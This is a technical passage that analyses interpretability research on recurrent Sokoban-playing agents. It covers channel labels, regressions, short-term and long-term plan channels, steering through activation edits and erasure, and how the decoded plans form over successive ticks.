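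Taufeeque and colleagues measured the shifts by fitting a linear regression for each channel. Each regression predicts the channel's activation from the board and the moves, which is the opposite direction to a probe.

It uses 17 features of a square. Five describe the current board: whether the square holds the agent, plain floor, a box off target, a box on a target or an empty target. The other 12 describe the future, with three for each direction. One is whether a box will go that way from the square, one is whether the agent will, and the third is whether the network's action at this step is a move that way, which has the same value on every square. Write $\phi_m(r,c)$ for feature $m$ at row $r$ and column $c$, and $(\Delta r, \Delta c)$ for the shift of channel $k$. The model is then:

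$$\hat h_k(r,c) = \beta_{k,0} + \sum_{m=1}^{17} \beta_{k,m}\,\phi_m(r-\Delta r,\; c-\Delta c)$$

The researchers tried every shift from −2 to 2 both horizontally and vertically, which gives 25 candidates per channel, and kept the one with the lowest error. They then inspected all 96 channels and judged that the method had found the right shift for each.

The same regressions give a check on the labels, through the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. For comparison, the researchers ran them again with only the five board features. These are the averages:

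| Channels | All 17 features | Board features only |
|---|---|---|
| Box-movement | 66.4% | 20.8% |
| Agent-movement and next-action | 50.8% | 13.3% |
| Combined-path | 48.0% | 23.4% |
| Entity | 76.7% | 70.7% |
| Unlabelled | 40.2% | 15.5% |

The paper's text puts the board-only correlations below 20% for all channels, but its table contradicts this, most obviously for the entity channels, which should correlate highly with the board given their label. For the movement channels, the current contents of a square still explain very little of the activity, and future moves explain a good deal more.

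The paper pools the agent-movement channels with the eight next-action channels. The ten agent-movement channels alone average about 55%, still below the figure for boxes. The regression and the probes therefore both show that the network records box routes more cleanly than walking routes. Individual channels vary a lot. L1H17 and L1H13 reach 74% and 73%, while the box-movement channels range from 36% for L2H15 to 86% for L1H27.

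A correlation of 66.4% is modest support for the idea that the channel is a map of future pushes. It corresponds to about 44% of the variation in the channel's activity, and the 50.8% correlation for agent channels corresponds to about 26%, so more than half of the variation is unexplained in both cases.

The researchers reasonably treat the figures as lower bounds. Every future-move feature is either 0 or 1, whereas the activations are graded and change as the plan develops. In an invented example, ten squares on a 100-square board have pushes ahead. A channel's activation is 1 on the square of the next push, halves with each later push, and is zero on the other 90 squares. The channel separates the two kinds of square perfectly, so its AUC is 100%, but its correlation with the 0-or-1 feature is only about 53%. This is why the short-term box-movement channels can have AUCs above 95% for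 pushes in the next ten steps while their correlations look mediocre.

The regression also counts rejected plans as errors. If the network marks two possible routes for a box, the marks on the unused route count as noise because the features record only what the agent went on to do. A channel that holds plans should produce errors of this kind, but a mislabeled channel would produce errors too, and the correlation does not distinguish between the two cases. It also does not show which of the 17 features account for the fit, so a high correlation for a box-right channel does not by itself show that the channel tracks pushes to the right.

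Adding the 12 future-move features raises the average correlation by about 46 points for the box-movement channels, 37 points for the agent-movement channels, and 25 points for both the combined-path and the unlabelled channels. On this measure, the 29 combined-path channels are no more plan-like than the 21 channels that the researchers could not interpret. The 59 path channels therefore look less distinct from the other 37 than the 30 box- and agent-movement channels do from the rest. The case for grouping all 59 together has to rest on what happens when researchers disturb each set.

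Like the 1×1 baseline probe, the board-only regression is a weak baseline because it receives the contents of only one square. Some of the future-move features' advantage may come from nearby walls and boxes that make certain moves likely.

### Entering a square or leaving it

The channels and the probes of Bush and colleagues describe box pushes in the same way, by the square that the box leaves. They describe the agent's moves differently. An agent-movement channel marks the square that the agent leaves, whereas agent approach direction belongs to the square that the agent enters. For the box that goes down twice and right twice, the labels at the start are:

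| Square | Box channels | Box push direction | Agent channels | Agent approach direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | none | NEVER | down | NEVER |
| B2 | down | DOWN | down | DOWN |
| B3 | down | DOWN | left | DOWN |
| A3 | none | NEVER | down | LEFT |
| A4 | none | NEVER | right | DOWN |
| B4 | right | RIGHT | right | RIGHT |
| C4 | right | RIGHT | none | RIGHT |

The two descriptions of the box are identical. The two descriptions of the agent match on only two of the seven squares, B2 and B4, which the agent crosses in a straight line. They differ most on the squares where the agent turns, and whether it gets around the box depends on those squares.

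Agent approach direction has the advantage of giving a push the same label for the agent and the box. Under the channels' convention, the mark on the agent's square is its next move, so a network can choose an action from that square alone. The 2024 agent probe of Taufeeque and colleagues also follows the channels' convention, although they described their labels as the same as those of Bush and colleagues.

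Agent-movement channels differ in how they treat pushes. According to the notes, L1H21, L1H29 and L2H31 mark the agent's moves whether or not it is pushing a box. L0H18 and L0H10 mark what the notes call agent-exclusive moves, which seems to mean moves without a box. In the example, a channel for all downward moves would mark B1, B2 and A3, but an agent-exclusive one would mark only A3. The notes describe L2H5 as marking squares that the agent will enter from the left. This follows Bush and colleagues' convention of marking the square entered, although the inventory lists L2H5 among the channels that mark the square the agent moves off.

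The regression cannot determine which convention suits a channel better. For moves in any one direction, the square being entered is always one step past the square being left, so switching conventions is the same as shifting the channel by one square. Because the regression can use any shift of up to two squares, it would fit nearly as well under either convention.

The shifts suggest that the truth is somewhere in between. They depend on the direction that a channel represents, which they would not if the encoder displaced every channel equally. All six box- and agent-movement channels for upward moves sit at least one row too high, but only three of the eight for downward moves do. All six channels for leftward moves sit one column too far left, compared with one of the ten for rightward moves. The marks therefore tend to be shifted towards the square being entered. "The square from which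 a box will go down" is a convenient description once the shifts have been corrected, but the network did not have to assign each move to a single square, because its kernels read a 3×3 patch and can allow for a displacement of one square in whatever channel they read.

If the marks in the other network are skewed in the same direction, that could explain why the 1×1 probes of Bush and colleagues did moderately better with approach labels than with exit labels, even if the network is not biased toward either concept.

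### Why the hidden state is enough

The inventory covers only the hidden state and leaves out each layer's cell state, which has another 32 channels. This omission matters less than it would in a typical LSTM, where the cell state is the long-term store, because this network's cell state carries little from one step to the next.

Mean-ablation at the first tick of every step reduced the network's performance by 21.3% when applied to the cell state, 2.7% when applied to the forget gate, and 100% when applied to the hidden state or any other gate. These reductions are relative to the intact network's success rate, so a 21.3% reduction would leave the network solving about 60% of medium levels.

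If averages can stand in for the forget gate $f$ and the old cell state, then their product in the update is just a constant, $\mu$. The two equations for the memories shrink to:

$$c \approx \mu + i \odot j$$

$$h \approx o \odot \tanh(\mu + i \odot j)$$

The previous step enters both equations only through the gates $i$, $j$ and $o$, each of which applies a kernel to the old hidden state. The network therefore rewrites the plan at every update, using the old hidden state and the current observation, rather than storing it between moves. The kernels determine whether an activation in the hidden state persists, spreads to the next square or disappears.

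The approximation has limits. The ablated network loses a fifth of its successes, and the levels it loses may be the ones that need the longest memory. The ablation also applies only to the first tick, so it does not rule out that the cell state carries information between the ticks of a single step. The researchers also found one place where the forget gate matters, the GNA channels, which use it to build up the next action over successive ticks.

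## Short-term and long-term channels for squares used twice

Some levels require the agent to push two boxes across the same square at different times and in different directions. A map with one arrow per square cannot express that plan, because the shared square needs two arrows and some sign of which comes first.

A small made-up level shows the problem. Columns run from A to D and rows from 1 to 4, starting at the top left. The boxes are on B3 and C2, the targets are D3 and C4, D2 is a wall, and the agent starts on A3. The quickest solution takes eight moves:

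| Move | Agent | Box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A3 to B3 | first box right, B3 to C3 |
| 2 | B3 to C3 | first box right, C3 to D3 |
| 3 to 6 | C3 to B3, B2, B1 and C1 | none |
| 7 | C1 to C2 | second box down, C2 to C3 |
| 8 | C2 to C3 | second box down, C3 to C4 |

The first box leaves C3 to the right and the second leaves it downwards. Bush and colleagues' probe label, box push direction, covers only the next box to leave a square, so at the start it is RIGHT on B3 and C3 and DOWN on C2. Someone who followed these labels would push the second box down to C3 and then right, into the first box, and would find no route to the target on C4. The label on C3 changes to DOWN only after move 2. The direction labels that Taufeeque and colleagues used in 2024 have the same limit, since they cover only the next move from a square. A decoded map can therefore leave a target unconnected even when the plan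 is complete.

Separate channels for each direction do not solve the problem by themselves. If the channels for right and down were both active on C3, nothing would show which push came first, so the first box to reach C3 could go either way. The two channels would probably not both stay active anyway, because short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at a square until one remains.

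### Near and distant pushes

The network that Taufeeque and colleagues examined in 2025 has a second set of channels for later pushes. The short-term channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and the long-term channels predict moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. In the paper's words, the two sets can express "first time go right, second time go down". Seven of the 20 box-movement channels are long-term, with at least one for each direction:

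| Direction | Short-term | Long-term |
|---|---|---|
| Up | L0H13, L2H6 | L0H24 |
| Down | L0H2, L1H17, L1H19 | L0H14, L0H20, L1H14 |
| Left | L0H31, L1H11, L1H27, L2H20 | L0H23 |
| Right | L0H9, L0H17, L1H13, L2H15 | L1H15, L2H9 |

The short-term box-movement channels predict pushes in the next 10 steps with AUCs above 95%, and the long-term channels predict later pushes about as well. The next-action channels have the shortest range. Their AUC is about 100% for the immediate move and falls steeply after that.

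An AUC of 95% means that if a push will happen on one square of a 100-square board, about five other squares will score higher on average. The channel narrows the push down to a small part of the board but often doesn't pick out the exact square. Some of the higher-scoring squares may be ones where the agent will push a box in the same direction at another time.

The 2024 box probe had already shown that the network's memory contains information about distant pushes, predicting box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But it took all three layers as input, so it could combine short-term and long-term channels without showing that they were different. A probe for the next push also has to discount the long-term channels on a square like C3, where they mark the wrong direction for that push.

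The two sets are not sharply separated. In their notes, the researchers also label L1H9, a combined-path channel, as long-term. They describe L2H24 as holding long-term moves but do not label it that way. L1H15 may count as long-term because it mainly marks pushes that finish on a target, which come at the end of a box's route.

The short-term and long-term ranges are also much less precise than the timetable of actions that Bush and colleagues looked for in the other network. They are enough for most plans, since the network needs only the order of two pushes on a square, not the exact time of each.

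### Activity around the first push

To see when a mark moves from one set to the other, Taufeeque and colleagues collected squares where the agent first moved in another direction and later moved down. They aligned the episodes so that the first move fell at time 0, then averaged the activations of three long-term down channels (L0H14, L0H20 and L1H14) and three short-term ones (L0H2, L1H17 and L1H19).

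Well before time 0, the long-term channels already mark the later push, while the short-term channels are inactive. The short-term channels become active once the first move is over, and the long-term activity falls. On C3, the sequence would be:

| Time | Box push direction | L0H9 (short-term right) | L0H14 (long-term down) | L1H17 (short-term down) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before move 2 | RIGHT | active | active | inactive |
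| After move 2 | DOWN | inactive | active, then fading | active |
| After move 8 | NEVER | inactive | inactive | inactive |

The rise in the short-term channels is better evidence of a transfer than the fall in the long-term ones. The researchers aligned the episodes on the first move, and the second follows after a different delay in each. Over time, the agent has made the second move on more of the squares, and the network deletes moves that the agent has made. Average long-term activity would therefore fall even without a transfer, but this would not explain why short-term activity rises at time 0.

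The researchers chose the squares by what the agent eventually did, so the averages also leave out later pushes that the network planned and then dropped. The averages show that the long-term channels represent pushes that do happen, but not how often those channels mark pushes that never happen.

The same pattern holds for left and right, but not for up, where long-term activity does not fall after the first move. This exception involves a single channel, L0H24, which is the only long-term channel for upward pushes. According to the researchers' notes, L0H24 counts as long-term because it stays active after the short-term channel has started to mark the push. L0H14 instead fades as other channels take over. The label "long-term" therefore covers at least two kinds of behaviour, and upward pushes seem to be copied into the short-term channels without being cleared from the long-term one.

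### How the right push holds back the down push

Taufeeque and colleagues traced the transfer through the gates of L1H17. They averaged other channels' contributions to each gate over squares where the agent pushes a box right at time 0 and pushes a box down later.

Before the right push, L0H14 holds the later down push and feeds into both the $j$ gate and the $o$ gate of L1H17. On its own, this input would activate L1H17. But L0H9, which marks the coming right push, makes a large negative contribution to the $j$ gate. That gate is a sigmoid, so a large negative input brings it close to zero. The update for the cell state then loses its second term:

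$$c = f \odot c_{\text{old}} + i \odot j \;\approx\; f \odot c_{\text{old}}$$

No new content enters the cell state $c$, whatever the value of $i$, and the forget gate $f$ shrinks the existing content at every tick. With $f$ at 0.5, for instance, only an eighth remains after the three ticks of one step. When $c$ is near zero, the hidden state $h$ is too, even if L0H14 keeps driving the $o$ gate, because that gate only scales what the cell state contains.

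Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose that everything except L0H9 adds 2 to the input of the $j$ gate, that L0H9 subtracts 6 while the right push is pending, and that the cell state holds nothing from earlier ticks:

| | Before the right push | After the right push |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the $j$ gate | 2 − 6 = −4 | 2 |
| $j$ | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| $i$ | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| $c$ | −0.02 | −0.79 |
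| $o$ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| $h$ | −0.01 | −0.59 |

Only the contribution from L0H9 changes, and the hidden state of L1H17 becomes about 40 times as strong. (The result is negative because L1H17 marks its squares with negative numbers. The researchers' notes list its cell state, output gate and hidden state as all negative on these squares, which can't be right, since two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. The signs in the table are one consistent choice, and the argument works equally well with others.)

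L0H9 can remove the mark more easily through the $j$ gate, which any sufficiently large negative input drives close to zero. The $i$ and $o$ gates use tanh, which turns a large negative input into a value near −1, so strong suppression there could reverse the mark instead of removing it. To bring either of those gates close to zero, L0H9 would have to cancel the other inputs almost exactly.

Once the agent has made the right push, the network deletes that move from L0H9 and the suppression ends. The $j$ gate opens, and the down push appears in L1H17. Because the second layer uses the first layer's new output within the same tick, L1H17 can start to respond in the same tick that L0H9 becomes inactive. L1H17 receives the down push from both the long-term store and L0H2, a short-term down channel that is inactive until the first push is over.

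This trace shows which inputs reached the gates of L1H17, and the equations show that such inputs are enough to suppress the channel. The trace is weaker evidence that L0H9 is necessary, because other channels for rightward pushes might suppress L1H17 without it. The researchers also averaged over many squares, which could hide cases where L1H17 activates early for the down push or where another channel provides most of the suppression.

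### Order, distance and repeated use

In the made-up level, the down push on C3 is eight moves away at the start, which is within the usual range of the short-term channels, but the pending right push would still keep it out of L1H17. The transfer on a square used twice therefore depends on whether the first push is over, not on how many moves remain before the second.

This may explain part of the difference in AUC. The further away a push is, the more likely another box will cross the square first, which keeps the later push out of the short-term channels. It probably does not explain the whole difference. According to the notes on L2H13, a combined-path channel, distant rightward pushes fade from it 5 to 10 moves before the agent makes them. The notes do not mention any earlier push on the same square, and suppression by L0H9 could not explain a transfer on a square that only one box crosses.

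The mechanism also does not explain how the network decides which push comes first. L0H9 can inhibit L1H17 only if the right push is already in a short-term channel and the down push is not. Relatedly, the agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first to save walking. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain how or when the network switches between boxes.

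A short-term and a long-term range would not be enough for every level. If boxes left a square in three different directions, the long-term channels could mark both of the later pushes, but those marks alone would not show which came first. Two pushes in the same direction are also difficult because the network has to delete the first from the short-term channels while keeping the second in the long-term ones. The analysis of the transfer covers only pushes in different directions.

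The agent revisits squares far more often than boxes do. In the made-up level, it leaves B3 to the right on move 2 and upwards on move 4. Yet only one of the network's ten agent-movement channels, L2H21, is long-term. It marks distant moves to the right and also some downward moves of the agent and boxes. The network may have less need to store distant walking moves because it can work out much of the walking later from the box routes. The long-term box channels also contain part of the agent's future path, since every push also moves the agent.

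L2H21 also affects how the network picks its next move. It contributes negatively to L2H26, the grid next-action channel for right, which removes from that channel the squares that the agent will leave to the right only much later. Without this subtraction, the network could pick a move from the agent's current square that is planned for much later.

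## Tests of whether the channels control behaviour

A network can hold information that it does not use. The probes that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024 recover at least some information about which box the agent will move next and to which target. But when the researchers edited the activations so that the next-box probe picked out a different box, the agent's action changed to match only 5.5% of the time. Edits with the next-target probe worked 4.6% of the time.

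The same researchers therefore set two conditions for calling a plan "causally represented". Write $z_t$ for the network's activations at step $t$, $s_k$ for a possible later state of the game, $a_k$ for the action the agent takes there, and $m$ for a simple model such as a linear probe. The first condition is that the model can read the plan from the activations with reasonable accuracy:

$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k) \quad \text{for } k > t$$

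The second condition is that if researchers change $z_t$ so that $m$ gives a different action, the agent must take that action. Probe scores, AUCs and correlations are relevant only to the first condition.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues used their probes' weight vectors to make the edits. Adding the vector $w_k$ for a class to the cell state $g_{x,y}$ at a square raises the probe's score for that class there:

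$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers built levels that the agent can solve by a short route or a long one, and where it takes the short one without intervention. In "Agent-Shortcut" levels, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by either route. In "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes start next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either route. The researchers designed 25 levels of each kind, then rotated and reflected each level to get eight versions, making 200 levels of each kind.

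In each edit, the researchers added the vector for NEVER on all the squares of the short route at every step. They also added the vector for one direction on a single square, to start the agent or the box along the long route. This was the first square of the long path for a walk, and the box's starting square for a push. They stopped adding the direction once the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route.

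They edited one layer at a time and repeated everything with five trained probes. As a baseline, they used five sets of random vectors of similar length. The table shows the percentage of successes, with the standard deviation across the five probes:

| | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer walk, trained vectors | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 98.8 ± 0.0 |
| Longer walk, random vectors | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 |
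| Longer push, trained vectors | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 80.6 ± 2.4 |
| Longer push, random vectors | 31.5 ± 13.9 | 30.9 ± 25.8 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The edit gave a direction for only one square of the long route, so the network had to compute the rest. In the examples the researchers drew, the plan decoded after four steps had switched to the long route. The arrow on the edited square is weak evidence of the switch because the researchers put it there, but they had not edited the rest of the long route.

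The random vectors did surprisingly well in the walking test, but their results varied widely. In the third layer, the mean was 27.8% and the standard deviation 37.9%, which is possible only if at least one of the five random sets sent the agent the long way in more than 60% of the levels. The random vectors probably did well because the researchers added one to every square of the short path. If this disrupts whatever the network stores there, only the long path is left. The walking test therefore partly measures how easy it is to block a route.

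The best evidence that the vectors' content matters comes from pushes in the third layer, where the trained vectors worked in 80.6% of levels and the random ones in 4.1%. The evidence from the first layer is much weaker, because the trained vectors' lead of about 25 points is less than twice the random vectors' standard deviation.

Adding only the direction, without the NEVER vectors, made both kinds of edit less successful, and success fell much more for walks than for pushes. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network plans the agent's walks largely by avoiding squares marked NEVER, and that it relies less on this when planning box routes. This would also help explain why random vectors on the short path could divert a walk.

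The researchers also varied the strength of the edit by multiplying the vectors by a factor, and success fell when the factor was too small or too large. Adding directions on two or three squares of the long route helped when the factor was small but did harm when it was large. The researchers think large additions produce activations unlike any the network had in training. A failed edit may therefore mean only that its strength was wrong.

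A layer's accuracy in predicting pushes does not reliably predict how well edits to that layer control them. The box probes have the same macro F1 of 0.87 in the first and third layers, but edits in the third layer succeed far more often. Pushes are also harder to steer than walks, although they are easier to decode in every layer. Some of this difficulty may come from the task, since a trial also counts as a failure if the agent pushes the box the long way and then gets stuck.

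Bush and colleagues kept renewing their edits to the cell state, so the edits could keep affecting the network even if each addition faded quickly. This may explain why the edits worked even though the cell state in the other network carries little from one step to the next.

### Replacing thinking steps with a vector

The edits make the agent play worse in the Shortcut levels. Bush and colleagues also tried to make it play better, using the 200 Cutoff levels, where a box at the mouth of a corridor can lead the agent to block its own way. The agent solves none of these levels when it has to act immediately, so they counted any level it solved after an edit as a success.

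The researchers tried two edits, separately and together. The agent edit added a direction vector on the target at the corridor mouth, as if the network had already planned to walk in. The box edit added a direction vector on the near box's square, to make the agent push the box out of the way. They repeated each edit at every tick until the agent moved that box.

Without thinking steps, the agent always failed certain levels, but it solved them with the right vector in the right layer. This is good evidence of control, because damaging a network is unlikely to improve its play. The researchers also tested random vectors here. That comparison is still needed because any disturbance that kept the agent away from the box for a few steps would give the network extra ticks, which are enough to solve most of these levels.

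In the second layer, the agent edit was highly successful, but the box edit did no better than random vectors. In the third layer, the box edit did much better than the agent edit. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts within its plan in the second layer, or between the second and third. If so, a planned step onto the corridor target would rule out the push that covers it. An agent edit in the third layer would come too late to do this, but a box edit there could still change the box's route directly.

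The success rates fit this explanation but can't confirm it. They do show that a layer can have an accurate probe even when its vectors fail to control behaviour, because the second layer has the most accurate 1×1 box probe of the three. Box vectors from the same layer steered the agent in 72.7% of the Box-Shortcut levels, so a vector that controls behaviour in one kind of level can fail in another.

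### Forcing a single move

Taufeeque and colleagues objected in 2024 that these were toy levels, most of which do not require long-term planning. They tested their own probes on hard Boxoban levels and tried to change single moves throughout the game. They also used a more precise edit, which they said was necessary to see any causal effect on such levels. With $h$ for the activations, $p$ for the probe's weight vector for the desired direction and $\alpha$ for a target score, the edit is:

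$$h' = h + \max(0,\; \alpha - p \cdot h)\,\frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}$$

This is the smallest change that brings the score up to $\alpha$, and it leaves $h$ unchanged if the score is already at least $\alpha$. Suppose $p$ is (3, 4), $h$ is (1, 0) and $\alpha$ is 13. The score starts at 3, and the edit changes $h$ to (2.2, 1.6), which scores 13. Adding $p$, as Bush and colleagues did, would raise the score to 28. The 2024 edit also set the scores of the other four classes to zero.

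At the best strengths the researchers found, edits with the box probe produced the requested move 49.3% of the time, and edits with the agent probe 7.1%. The box edits tended to fail when the new move would have caused an obvious deadlock, such as pushing a box against a wall that it would later have to leave. The researchers therefore added a "best-case" score, for which they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without such a deadlock. On this measure, the box probe scored 82.5% and the agent probe 20.7%.

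The best-case score is generous because it allows three attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 7.1% per attempt would give a best-case score of 19.8%, and 49.3% would give 87.0%, so the extra attempts alone could account for the whole increase over the average score. An agent that chose among the four moves at random would match the request a quarter of the time and have a best-case score of about 58%. By the average score, the box probe does about twice as well as chance. The agent probe does far worse than chance, presumably because the edit usually didn't change the agent's move.

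In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels directly, according to their labels, to make the agent take a different action from the one it would have taken. They did this on 10,000 transitions, or single moves of the game, and counted a success if the agent took any alternative action that they were aiming for. This appears to be the best-case measure again, and they compare their results with the best-case scores of the 2024 probes:

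| What the researchers edited | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels (PNA) | 99.7 ± 0.2 |
| Grid next-action channels (GNA) | 98.9 ± 0.4 |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1 ± 1.9 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 ± 2.1 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 ± 2.1 |
| Activations, using the 2024 box probe | 82.5 ± 2.5 |
| Activations, using the 2024 agent probe | 20.7 ± 0.7 |

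The scores for the next-action channels confirm their labels but provide little evidence about the plan, because these channels come right before the final layers that choose the move. The score for the box-movement channels is more informative because many of them are in earlier layers, where a change has to pass through other channels before it affects the action.

If each attempt succeeded independently, a success rate of only about 48% per direction would produce a best-case score of 86.3%. The box-movement result is therefore less impressive than it looks, though still well above chance. The agent-movement channels' score of 53.2% is slightly below the 58% that random moves would give. A comparison with random edits, like the one Bush and colleagues ran, would show how much of each score comes from merely disturbing the network.

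### Why edits to the agent's path work in one study and not in the other

The agent vectors of Bush and colleagues succeeded in 90% to 99% of their levels. The 2024 agent probe reached 20.7% at best, and the agent-movement channels reached 53.2%. The studies used different networks and measured quite different things.

Bush and colleagues required the agent to solve a whole level as intended. Their levels make this easier than changing one action, because both routes lead to the same place and the agent loses only a few steps by taking the longer one. The researchers blocked the short route on every square and kept the edit in place from step to step, which gave the network time to adjust the rest of its plan.

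In the single-move tests, by contrast, the researchers asked for an arbitrary change midway through a game, and the new move would often have been pointless. They also left the old plan in place on the surrounding squares. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that this contradictory information was one reason their edits failed.

The agent may also be pushing a box at the time of the edit. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the agent-movement channels affect the action only when the agent is not pushing a box, and their 10,000 transitions included steps with and without a push. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent has to walk to the boxes before it can push any, so the edits occur when these channels affect the action.

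This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by scoring the walking steps separately. If agent edits do work only on walking steps, then at least 53.2% of the transitions were walking steps and at most 46.8% were pushes. Box edits succeeded 86.3% of the time, so if the researchers scored both groups on the same transitions, box edits must also have worked on many walking steps. That is possible, because the box-movement channels feed into the agent-movement channels, but it would mean that the two groups' roles overlap.

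Tests from 2024 on two small levels support the general idea. In the first level, a single box stands next to its target, and the agent can reach it by two equally good paths. Without intervention, the agent took three steps to the right, turned back and went left. When Taufeeque and colleagues used the agent probe to mark one of the paths on the first step, the agent followed whichever path they marked. So even a probe that scores 7.1% on hard levels can control the agent when the only choice left is which path to walk.

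The second level is nearly empty, so the agent can push the box along many routes. In such open levels, the agent probe had less influence and the box probe guided the agent better. The agent followed the box edits for four steps, but when the researchers stopped editing, it switched to a shorter route. They concluded that the network prioritises box directions and uses agent directions as secondary guidance.

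### Whether the probes missed the causal representation

Taufeeque and colleagues found that edits based on their channel labels were more effective than edits with the 2024 probes. This may be because the probes had found a representation that predicts the agent's behaviour without causing it. However, even a probe that reads the right channels can steer badly, because the weights that best predict a label are not always the best ones for changing behaviour.

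For example, suppose channel A marks future pushes to the left but also rises whenever the agent is nearby, and channel B only tracks how near the agent is. The best probe for pushes subtracts B from A. Adding the probe's weight vector to the activations therefore raises A, as intended, but also lowers B. If the rest of the network reads the plan from A alone, lowering B doesn't change the plan and gives a false value to any computation that uses B. Editing only A avoids this.

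The scores support this explanation much better for the agent probe than for the box probe. Direct edits to the agent-movement channels scored 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the probe. For boxes, the scores were 86.3% and 82.5%, a difference only about as large as the uncertainty in the two figures. Level difficulty may also have contributed to that difference, because the researchers tested the probes on hard levels, whereas the later study used medium ones unless otherwise noted.

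The explanation does not hold for probes in general. Bush and colleagues took their vectors from ordinary linear probes, and those vectors changed the agent's behaviour for whole episodes. Taufeeque and colleagues themselves call some of the earlier probes causal and describe them as combining information from the box- and agent-movement channels. A probe seems to mix channels that drive behaviour with others that only help it predict, which would make editing with its weights less precise than editing the channels directly.

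Taufeeque and colleagues ran a test without probes on a single level with one box and one target, where a route on the left takes 13 squares and one on the right takes 7. They wrote both routes into the network's starting hidden state, leaving each two squares short of the target. The network completed both, then kept the longer one and deleted the shorter one. When they left the long route three squares short and the short route two, the network kept the short one. The network usually finds the shortest route by itself, so the inserted marks determined the plan. This is only one level, but it shows that the network can complete a partial plan written into its hidden state.

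### Erasing what the channels carry over

Edits show that the channels can influence the agent. To test whether the network needs the plan that the channels carry from step to step, Taufeeque and colleagues erased that plan from chosen channels. They ran the network on only the previous observation, with its hidden state initially set to zero, and copied the resulting hidden state into those channels. The chosen channels then held only what the network could compute from one board in three ticks, while the other channels kept their full history.

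This is gentler than mean-ablation, because it targets memory and leaves the channels able to take part in computation within the current step.

The table gives the drop in the number of medium levels solved, relative to the intact network. The last column applies each drop to the intact network's success rate of 76.6%:

| Erased channels | Number | Relative drop (%) | Levels still solved |
|---|---|---|---|
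| All path channels | 59 | 57.6 ± 2.8 | about 32% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3 ± 2.4 | about 45% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5 ± 1.9 | about 69% |

Erasing 37 randomly selected path channels did about four times as much damage as erasing the same number of other channels, so the damage from erasing all the path channels was not greater just because they outnumber the others. The memory that the network needs for medium levels is therefore mostly in the path channels.

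The network still solved about a third of the levels with all 59 erased. It could still have used a plan in those levels, because at every step the path channels received three ticks' worth of planning from the previous board, and the network then ran three more ticks on the current one. Six ticks may well be enough for levels with short or obvious routes.

The test also does not show whether all 59 channels belong together. In the regressions, future moves explained no more of the activity in the 29 combined-path channels than in the unlabelled ones. A random selection of 37 path channels would contain about 19 of the 30 box- and agent-movement channels and 18 of the combined-path ones, so either set could have caused most of the damage. Erasing only the 29 combined-path channels would help settle this.

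The 10.5% drop for the remaining channels is small but real, about 8 in every 100 medium levels. Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that the unlabelled channels among them affect the action only through the short-term path channels, because several short-term channels predict the next action with an AUC above 99%. But this treats prediction as evidence of cause. A channel could predict the next action almost perfectly even if another channel also influenced that action directly.

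Some of the drop may come from plan information outside the path channels. L1H10, for example, is an entity channel that mainly marks targets, but according to the researchers' notes it also encodes the agent's future positions. The researchers described it as very important and recorded that ablating it changed 18 out of 20 levels. L2H19 is unlabelled, but seems to mark some squares the agent will visit.

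The erasure itself might also make the network play worse, even if the erased information was useless, because it creates a combination of channel states that would rarely, if ever, have occurred in training. The 37 edited channels are then in the state they would have near the start of an episode, while the other 59 may be in the state they reach halfway through a solution.

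## How the decoded plan changes over ticks

At the start of a level, the network's memory contains no plan for that level. The plan forms over the following ticks, and researchers can track its formation by decoding the memory after every tick instead of once per step.

### Accuracy over the first 15 ticks

Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 ticks on an unchanging board. After each tick, they used their 1×1 probes to decode both labels for every square and compared the results with what the agent and the boxes did after the pause. Macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for both labels in all three layers. The paper shows this rise in a plot but doesn't include a table of the values.

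In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found the same with the box probe on the other network. The probe's F1 started low, rose quickly over the thinking steps, and also rose between the ticks of a single step. The plan also grew, both in the number of squares with a predicted push and in the total length of unbroken arrow chains starting at a box. Chain length is useful because F1 does not measure whether routes are complete.

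F1 can rise even if the plan does not get better, because the labels record what the agent goes on to do, and the agent acts on its latest plan. If the network changed its plan at random at every tick and then carried out the last version, later plans would still predict its behaviour better than earlier ones. Solve rates indicate that the later plan is usually better, though not always. With six thinking steps, 6.9% of medium levels went from failed to solved in the network of Taufeeque and colleagues, and 2.2% went from solved to failed.

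Some of the rise that Bush and colleagues measured may also come from the probes. The researchers trained the probes only on third ticks, using whole episodes that averaged about 36 steps, so less than 3% of the training examples came from the first step of a level. The probes may decode an early memory state less accurately than a later one, even if both contain the same information. Training only on third ticks can't explain a rise from one third tick to the next, but the shortage of early examples could contribute to it.

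### Routes that grow and change

To see what changes as the scores rise, Bush and colleagues drew the decoded box routes as maps of arrows. They describe five recurring patterns and give five examples of each in an appendix. The examples all come from small levels they built by hand to make the plan easy to see. They chose the examples to illustrate the patterns and did not count how often each pattern occurs. Each example has six maps from one layer, taken either at each of the first six ticks or at the end of each of the first six steps. They do not mention holding the agent still, so it may have moved between some maps.

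Paths can grow forward from a box or backward from a target. When a path grows backward, its arrows still point towards the target, but each new arrow appears at the end further from it. In one level, a path growing forward from the bottom-right box meets a path growing backward from the top-right target. In another level, the whole route grows backward from the lower-right target to the lower-right box between the first and fifth ticks.

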